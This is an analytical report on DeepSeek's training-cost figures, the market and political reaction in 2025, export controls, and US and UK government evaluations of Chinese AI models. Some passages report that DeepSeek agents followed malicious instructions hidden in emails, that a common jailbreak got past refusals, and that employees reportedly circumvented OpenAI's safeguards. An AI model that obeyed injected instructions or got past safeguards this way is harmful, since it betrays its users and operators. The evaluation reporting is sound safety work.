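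The $2 hourly rent is an assumed price, which DeepSeek did not pay because it mostly runs its own data centres. The assumption is reasonable, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same price for the similar H100, with a range of $1.50 to $3. Over that range, V3's final run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the total left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and counts the chips only for the hours of the run. The 5,000 hours for post-training presumably don't include the cost of training an early R1-series model that DeepSeek used at that stage to improve V3's reasoning.

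Many people doubted the figure even as a final-run cost. One can check it by estimating the number of calculations. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. For V3 this gives:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, published shortly after the release, made this calculation and compared it with the speed of the chips. DeepSeek would have needed only about 23 percent of their theoretical capacity to finish in the reported time. Because that rate is unimpressive, the paper treated the run's high cost as the real puzzle and attributed it to the traffic between experts. The check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens, which outsiders can't verify from the published weights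 as they can the number of parameters. If the company had used twice as many tokens, the compute would double.

V3 took much less compute than comparable American models. Meta needed 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times V3's total, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates that model as no better than V3. Even the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and was significantly worse. The largest American runs used even more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends multiply to about 86 million GPU-hours, 31 times V3's total.

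### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought the company withheld the figure to hide that it had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI guessed that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million.

DeepSeek published figures for R1's training in September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 hours cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s, a quarter of the number DeepSeek had used for V3, so if the disclosure is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong about why the company had stayed silent.

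Epoch AI's guess was only about three times too high, partly by luck. It assumed the model wrote 65,536 answers in each training step, while DeepSeek reported 512. Each answer must have taken far more chip time than Epoch AI expected, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

The $294,000 covers only the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1. CTV News' headline, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, leaves this out, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added that the sum came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Together the two runs cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a smaller model, but doesn't include them in the total.

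DeepSeek charged customers $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one, although R1 may also have been somewhat cheaper to run. Patel and colleagues wrote that Google already had a reasoning model that was cheaper than R1 and about as good.

### What the company spent

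Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to presenting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. DeepSeek had labelled the figure correctly, but others misquoted it as the total cost. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips over its history. They estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. These totals depend on their estimate of how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer held, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

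| Estimate | What it counts | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million, DeepSeek | Chip time for V3's final run | What would it cost to repeat the run with a known method? |
| $294,000, DeepSeek | Chip time from V3's base model to R1 | What does it cost to add reasoning to a strong model? |
| Over $500 million, Patel and colleagues | Chips bought over the company's history | How much capital did DeepSeek need to get this far? |
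| $1.6 billion plus $944 million, Patel and colleagues | All servers and their operation | How large are its resources beside those of its rivals? |

At American companies, too, a training run costs much less than the research programme behind it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. It also found that final runs were a minority of research compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek had OpenAI's ratio, the research behind V3 and R1 would have taken about $60 million in compute. This figure is only illustrative, but it shows why $5.6 million isn't comparable with the billions that an American company spends in a year.

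### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year as developers find better methods. V3 would have been cheaper to train than older American models even if DeepSeek had only kept pace with this trend, so the relevant comparison is with the normal rate at which costs fall.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about a week after R1's release, that V3 was "on-trend at best". He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the American models by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. He therefore expected a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much as the American ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He described V3 as performing close to American models seven to ten months older, "for a good deal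 less cost".

V3 was exactly on Amodei's trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million, and behind it if Sonnet cost $30 million. Without the discount for V3's lower quality, the break-even point falls to about $22 million, and almost any reading of "a few" tens of millions puts V3 ahead. The conclusion therefore depends on a discount Amodei estimated himself and a cost he declined to disclose. DeepSeek's tests give the discount mixed support. A later version of Sonnet beat V3 by 50.8 to 42.0 percent at repairing software, but V3 won by 90.2 to 78.3 percent on MATH-500, perhaps helped by the reasoning it had learned from the early R1 model.

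Amodei had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had achieved. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, which a cheap and capable Chinese model seemed to discredit. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reached a similar conclusion. Its best estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and it described V3 as one example.

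Compared with Meta's models, however, V3 was well ahead of the trend. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a model should need about 1.6 times less than an equally good one released five months earlier. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used eleven times fewer GPU-hours. Part of that difference is due to Meta's choice of a dense design, which was already known to require more compute for a large model. Meta also published more about its training than any other American developer, so V3 looked more exceptional to people who relied on public information than to those inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

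The trend itself is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold to better algorithms after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* later allows that the compute needed might fall tenfold a year or more, and suggests that better training data might explain most of the decline. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest estimate, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. At that rate, V3 should have needed about 11 to 30 times less compute than a model seven to ten months older, such as Sonnet, and would have been behind the trend.

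The assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek are a threefold annual decline in costs, a cost of $50 million for Sonnet, a seven-month gap between the two models, and no discount for quality. Under those assumptions, V3 cost about a fifth of what the trend predicted, putting DeepSeek nearly a year and a half ahead of the trend. Under Amodei's assumptions, it was on trend or slightly behind. He did consider it new, and "geopolitically significant", that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

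## How the DeepSeek releases were read in early 2025

Most of what alarmed investors in late January 2025 had been public for a month. Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a post on his software blog, that DeepSeek released V3's weights without documentation on December 25, 2024, and added the technical report a day later. He was most interested in the training cost, and concluded that developers could now train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had trained V3 "on a joke of a budget", according to the technology site Maginative.

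Excitement about DeepSeek's V3 stayed mostly within the field. According to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, people admired the model, but the response was muted because OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on January 20, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. That week Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. That weekend DeepSeek's free app passed ChatGPT to rank first in Apple's US App Store (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025). On Sunday, January 26, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*,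 reported the comment the next morning and expected Nvidia's shares to open more than 10 percent lower.

Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86 percent that Monday. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15 percent and ASML, which supplies TSMC, fell nearly 8 percent. Froman (2025) wrote that prices partly recovered later in the week, in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

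### What leaders said that week

On Monday evening, Trump told House Republicans in Miami that DeepSeek's release was "a wake-up call for our industries", a phrase DW put in its headline. The official transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), shows that he was fairly relaxed about it. He considered a cheaper method "a positive", because American companies could use it too and spend less. He also doubted the story, saying "nobody really knows" if it was true.

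House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with Trump that evening, took a harder line, judging by the headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, warned in a letter that month that smugglers might be moving chips to China through Singapore.

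David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, wrote that R1 showed "the AI race will be very competitive". He also said it proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's AI safety rules, which he thought had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Sacks then told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not describe the evidence. OpenAI declined to give Nolan (2025) details for *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

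Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* noted that he also seemed to reject the idea that future advances would be cheaper to produce. Nvidia praised R1 as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model does better when it uses more compute to answer. Both companies had an interest in arguing that AI would keep needing more compute, since OpenAI was asking investors to pay for enormous data centres and Nvidia hoped to sell the chips for them.

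### What the fall in share prices can show

DeepSeek gave investors two reasons to expect lower earnings from Nvidia's chip sales, and so to value its shares less: competitive models seemed to need less compute than the market had assumed, and American AI companies seemed to face stronger Chinese competition. Huw Roberts described both in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors thought a "fast follower" could get much of the benefit of AI without paying to be at the frontier, but added that nobody knew whether this was true.

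The fall in Nvidia's share price shows that investors became less sure about spending on AI, but it is weak evidence of how good Chinese models were. Investors would have had the same worry about demand for chips if a French company had released R1. And if DeepSeek had matched OpenAI by buying twice as many Nvidia chips, China would have been just as capable, but Nvidia's shares might have risen.

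Investors may not have been reacting to new evidence about costs, because V3's training cost had been public for 32 days. R1 and the app's popularity were newer, but a free app can top the charts without being the most capable. Some investors may have sold because others were selling.

Nvidia's size was also a major reason the loss set a record. The company was worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, so even an ordinary daily decline could erase more value than most companies are worth. The Edge Singapore reported that Nvidia accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses by market value. Its shares had fallen by a larger percentage in a single day as recently as March 2020.

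Investors may also have been wrong about Nvidia even if they were right about DeepSeek's efficiency. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that cheaper training would bring in more developers and increase total demand for chips, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. A year later, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *DeepSought* that the predicted collapse had been "more of a hiccup".

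### The Sputnik comparison

Andreessen's comparison spread quickly, partly because it came with a recommendation for another national effort. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, recalled that Sputnik only "beeped", but that fear of falling behind led the US to launch a crash programme and land men on the moon. On this view, the scare is useful even if the rival's lead is small. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from such an effort.

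The columnist Fareed Zakaria went further in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, calling the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik" because a private company had done it "on the cheap". His argument therefore depended on the model's low cost and private development, but he then conceded that it was unclear how much the model had cost and whether the Chinese government had secretly helped.

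Others rejected the Sputnik comparison within days. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that the comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. Atalan noted that the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American help, while DeepSeek used American chips and research. He still warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could become a Sputnik moment if Washington did not adapt.

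Roberts gave the term a testable definition, which required China to surpass American capabilities. He saw two ways this might happen. Chinese companies could deploy cheap models across the economy until the productivity gains added up, or Chinese scientists could succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain. R1 was an example of neither, and he thought China was unlikely to overtake the US in advanced AI in the medium term if progress continued to depend on compute.

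The CFR fellows were also fairly calm. Michael Horowitz thought American companies remained ahead, but that being first might not be worth much, since DeepSeek could build on existing models. Adam Segal described considerable national pride in China, where *China Daily* wrote of a "historic moment". But he found nobody there who thought the contest was over.

### The claim that China had caught up

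The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* stated this view without qualification. It said that a Chinese model was "now as good as the leading U.S. AI models" and that China "might be in the lead". Its evidence was that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning at 2 percent of the price. (At the two companies' listed output prices, the figure was nearly 4 percent.) Hetzner also wrote that China might soon surpass the United States. If this was right, American companies could no longer rely on money and chips to stay ahead. The Diplomat's article also warned that China would gain influence abroad if the best American models remained closed.

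R1 was about as good as o1, but OpenAI had already built the stronger o3, so China wasn't in the lead. The experts who had put China two or three years behind were wrong about reasoning models, since DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months.

Headlines were sometimes stronger than the articles below them. *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, had a headline stating that R1 "reportedly surpasses" leading American models. In the article, Jack Burnham wrote only that, according to DeepSeek, R1 performed favourably on key tests. US government testers examined DeepSeek's models later that year.

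### Had export controls failed, or not yet worked?

Critics of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on the weakened H800 chips, which suggested that restricting hardware couldn't stop a team with good enough engineers. The Diplomat's article concluded that Western efforts to hold back Chinese AI were probably futile. Atalan thought controls would still make it hard for China to serve models to users around the world, but he wanted narrower, better-enforced controls instead of "blanket restrictions". Kat Duffy, another CFR fellow, warned that scarcity was pushing Chinese developers towards cheap, energy-saving models, which many countries want more than AGI.

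Defenders of the export controls also pointed to DeepSeek's chips. Roberts noted that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the US restricted them in October 2023, so the stricter rules had not had time to take full effect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a strong effect. He expected the gap between the two countries to widen as American companies installed newer chips. On this view, the US should keep the controls, close the loopholes and wait. Rush Doshi of CFR likewise called it premature to weaken the controls, since DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes.

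Defenders of the export controls had the better explanation of V3. It was trained on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China under the 2022 rule, so it shows that the rule was too loose but is poor evidence of what a stricter rule would do. However, anyone can explain away any Chinese success by arguing that controls need more time. Bresnick avoided this problem by specifying when the effects should become visible, between early 2026 and early 2027.

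### Doubts about the low cost

On January 24, before the market fell, technology executive Neal Khosla, whose father was an early investor in OpenAI, accused DeepSeek of "faking" its low cost to justify low prices and hurt American competitors. The post, which Hetzner reproduces, contains no evidence. Doshi described a more moderate group, the "downplayers", who suspected that DeepSeek had a supply of advanced chips that it could not admit to using. If they were right, investors had panicked over a false cost figure, and Washington should have been looking for chip smuggling.

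A weaker objection was that the $5.6 million was real but incomplete, as DeepSeek itself had said. Journalists added to the confusion by attributing the cost of V3's final training run to R1. Meyer wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1, "released in December", for less than $6 million, and as late as April CyberScoop described the sum as the cost of R1's final run.

The American figures used for comparison were even less certain. Roberts compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which makes V3 about 14 times cheaper. Burnham compared it with Western models that "can reportedly cost nearly $1 billion", which makes it almost 180 times cheaper. The two ratios differ because of the models chosen for comparison, so readers could get very different impressions even if DeepSeek had reported its own figure honestly.

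### The claim that Beijing directed the release

Khosla also called DeepSeek a "ccp state psyop", and two think tanks published milder versions of the idea. In his FDD brief, Burnham wrote that R1's release in Trump's first week "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American AI and in export controls. Atalan noted that before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories had announced models that they said could match o1. He called these simultaneous releases "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government".

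Atalan's only evidence for that judgement, which CSIS published, was the timing of the releases. He cited no instruction from an official, no account from anyone at the companies and no sign of shared planning. The timing has simpler explanations. Chinese offices close for the Lunar New Year, which began on January 29, so companies had a reason to publish before the holiday. They were also competing to match the same American model. DeepSeek had used an early R1-series model to train V3, so R1 was well advanced by December. The government may still have had a role, since Beijing can influence any Chinese company, but "likely" was much too strong a word to base on timing alone.

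Atalan also described China as "allowing" the publication of R1's weights, and inferred that Beijing understood the logic of AI competition. Yet in the same commentary he attributed innovation to start-ups. His other advice was moderate, and he rejected the Sputnik comparison, so people who overstate Chinese intentions do not always argue for a harder policy.

Burnham's version, in which Beijing chose inauguration day to unsettle Americans, is also less convincing because the plan would have depended on investors, who took a week to notice the release. He recommended tighter limits on China's access to chips, restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology and more energy production at home, and most of these measures would make as much sense if DeepSeek had chosen the date itself.

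### The House committee's report

The House Select Committee on China published its report on DeepSeek on April 16. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". The report's four main findings concerned user data, censorship, distillation and chips.

The committee's evidence on data was good but incomplete. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' information in China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. Researchers at the security company Feroot had found code in the login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company banned from the American market in 2019. The committee admitted that the extent of any data transmission through China Mobile "remains unconfirmed", but it called the app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. It cited no case of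 Chinese officials obtaining an American's data. The finding also applies only to DeepSeek's app and website, because a company can run the open-weight model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything.

The evidence of censorship was stronger, because anyone could reproduce it by asking the chatbot about Taiwan or Tiananmen. The committee cited a test in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The press release left out that restriction and gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses".

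The committee based its distillation accusation on meetings with American companies and a letter from OpenAI, which wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee quoted part of the letter and kept the rest on file, so outsiders could not check the accusation. The committee's Democratic members worded their claims more carefully than the main press release did. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they wrote that DeepSeek had "likely" trained its model on unlawfully obtained material and left out the 85 percent figure.

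The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. It took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, which Nvidia could sell in China until that week. Another 10,000 were H800s, which were legal to sell there until October 2023, and 10,000 were A100s, the same number that DeepSeek's parent company had bought before the controls. The remaining 10,000 were H100s, which are the clearest sign of a possible violation, though that figure is also an estimate.

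The House Select Committee on the CCP also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. According to the headline of the Reuters article it cited, the charge was fraud, and the link to Nvidia chips came from media reports. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the committee wrote that Nvidia's records showed how the company's support had helped DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1". That would be evidence of help from an American supplier, not of smuggling.

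The committee added material on DeepSeek's links to the state, most of it indirect. The company's offices are in a government-subsidised technology district, and its founder studied under a professor whose research has military uses. Pro-Beijing social media accounts had promoted R1, but this does not show that anyone in government planned it. The district's planning documents refer to "Xi Jinping Thought", the president's official ideology, but the press release described DeepSeek itself as "ideologically aligned" with it. The best-documented funding, at least $420 million, came from the founder's own hedge fund.

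The committee called R1 both an "imitation" of American models and a warning that China could innovate rapidly despite US efforts to stop it. It recommended a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models, location checks built into chips, and closer monitoring of China's progress towards AGI. It also asked for controls on the H20, but the administration had already restricted that chip before the report came out (Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025).

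## Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, eight months after R1. It tested R1 and two stronger models DeepSeek had released since, R1-0528 and V3.1, against four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

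The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. NIST reported the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI then ran many of the same tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement over V3.1. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

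| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Attacking known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Security puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
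| GPQA | Doctoral-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the first evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is fair for the first three rows, where a model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. But it is wrong for general knowledge, where V3.1 was about one point behind, and for mathematics, where V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both tests. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score on one of those mathematics tests. DeepSeek was also improving quickly. V3.1 repaired more than twice as many software faults as R1.

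CAISI found larger differences in security. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those based on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as an email. With a common jailbreak, which words a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. These findings are good reasons for a company to be careful with the models, but they don't measure how far China is behind.

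### How CAISI arrived at eight months

Scores like these don't by themselves give a lag in months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, CAISI (2026) used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The AI models take the place of students and the benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model gets one number for its ability and each task gets one for its difficulty. CAISI's program looks for the numbers that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, assuming that:

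probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Under this formula, they equal e^(ability − difficulty). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI set the scale so that a 200-point lead triples the odds.

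OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. Suppose V4 solves a certain task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93 percent of the time (12.5 ÷ 13.5). On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58 percent of the time. On a task that V4 nearly always solves, the two models would look the same. (CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which makes the factor about 14 and leaves the 93 percent unchanged.)

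To convert points into months, CAISI plotted both countries' leading models by release date, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and fitted a trend line for each country. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, it gained about 57 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points either way, or about half a month at that rate. That margin covers only statistical noise, and a different choice of tests could change the estimate by much more.

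### Why DeepSeek's tests gave two months

In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999, which gives it three times V4's odds of solving any given task. The nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4, scored in percent, show where the disagreement comes from.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
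|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
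| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it, much as DeepSeek had suggested. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. These are CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

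The security puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench together carried half the weight of V4's result, while each mathematics test carried about a fifteenth. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and the security puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain.

DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI keeps the test private so that developers can't train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. V4 solved 74 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and scored 44 percent on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had similar scores of 73 and 41 percent. Models at this level probably do well on older tests, which have become too easy to separate them from the best models, and fall behind on newer and harder ones. That is a simpler explanation for V4's results than that it had seen the answers to the public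 tests. Like most developers, DeepSeek chose to report tests on which its model did well.

V4 did better on cost. The only American model CAISI found with similar ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In September 2025, by contrast, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.

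### Objections to the tests

Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests or check whether the questions are fair. CAISI defends keeping them private by correctly pointing out that public questions leak into training data. Most of its benchmarks are public anyway. It ran V4 on chips it rented itself, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score to show that it had set the model up correctly.

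A tester could also run many benchmarks and publish only those on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. Even if that is true, a suite fixed in advance can still favour one side. CAISI's next assessment, in July 2026, left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared except the security puzzles, where GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead. The omission of ARC-AGI-2 may therefore account for part of the difference between V4's eight-month lag and GLM-5.2's six-month lag.

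Token budgets are another possible source of bias. CAISI allowed each model a million tokens (by a weighted count) for PortBench and the security puzzles, and half that for SWE-bench Verified. It acknowledges its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the budget, the instructions and the software around the model. It used the same limits for every model, which is fair for comparing what models can do with a given number of tokens. A buyer might prefer to compare what they can do for the same money. That would help a cheap model such as V4, because the same money would buy more attempts.

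The political setting is harder to correct for. The administration ordered the evaluations, and they tested for Communist Party narratives but no other government's, which reflects that assignment. The results are less one-sided than Lutnick's summary. CAISI reported V4's cost advantage and found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a great improvement over the DeepSeek models of 2025. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

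The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a useful check because it answers to a different government. It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI had found the same match using different tests. When AISI used a larger set of tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task, each Chinese model still matched the same American models.

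### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

The first was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write a program that exploits the flaw. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models reached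 the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

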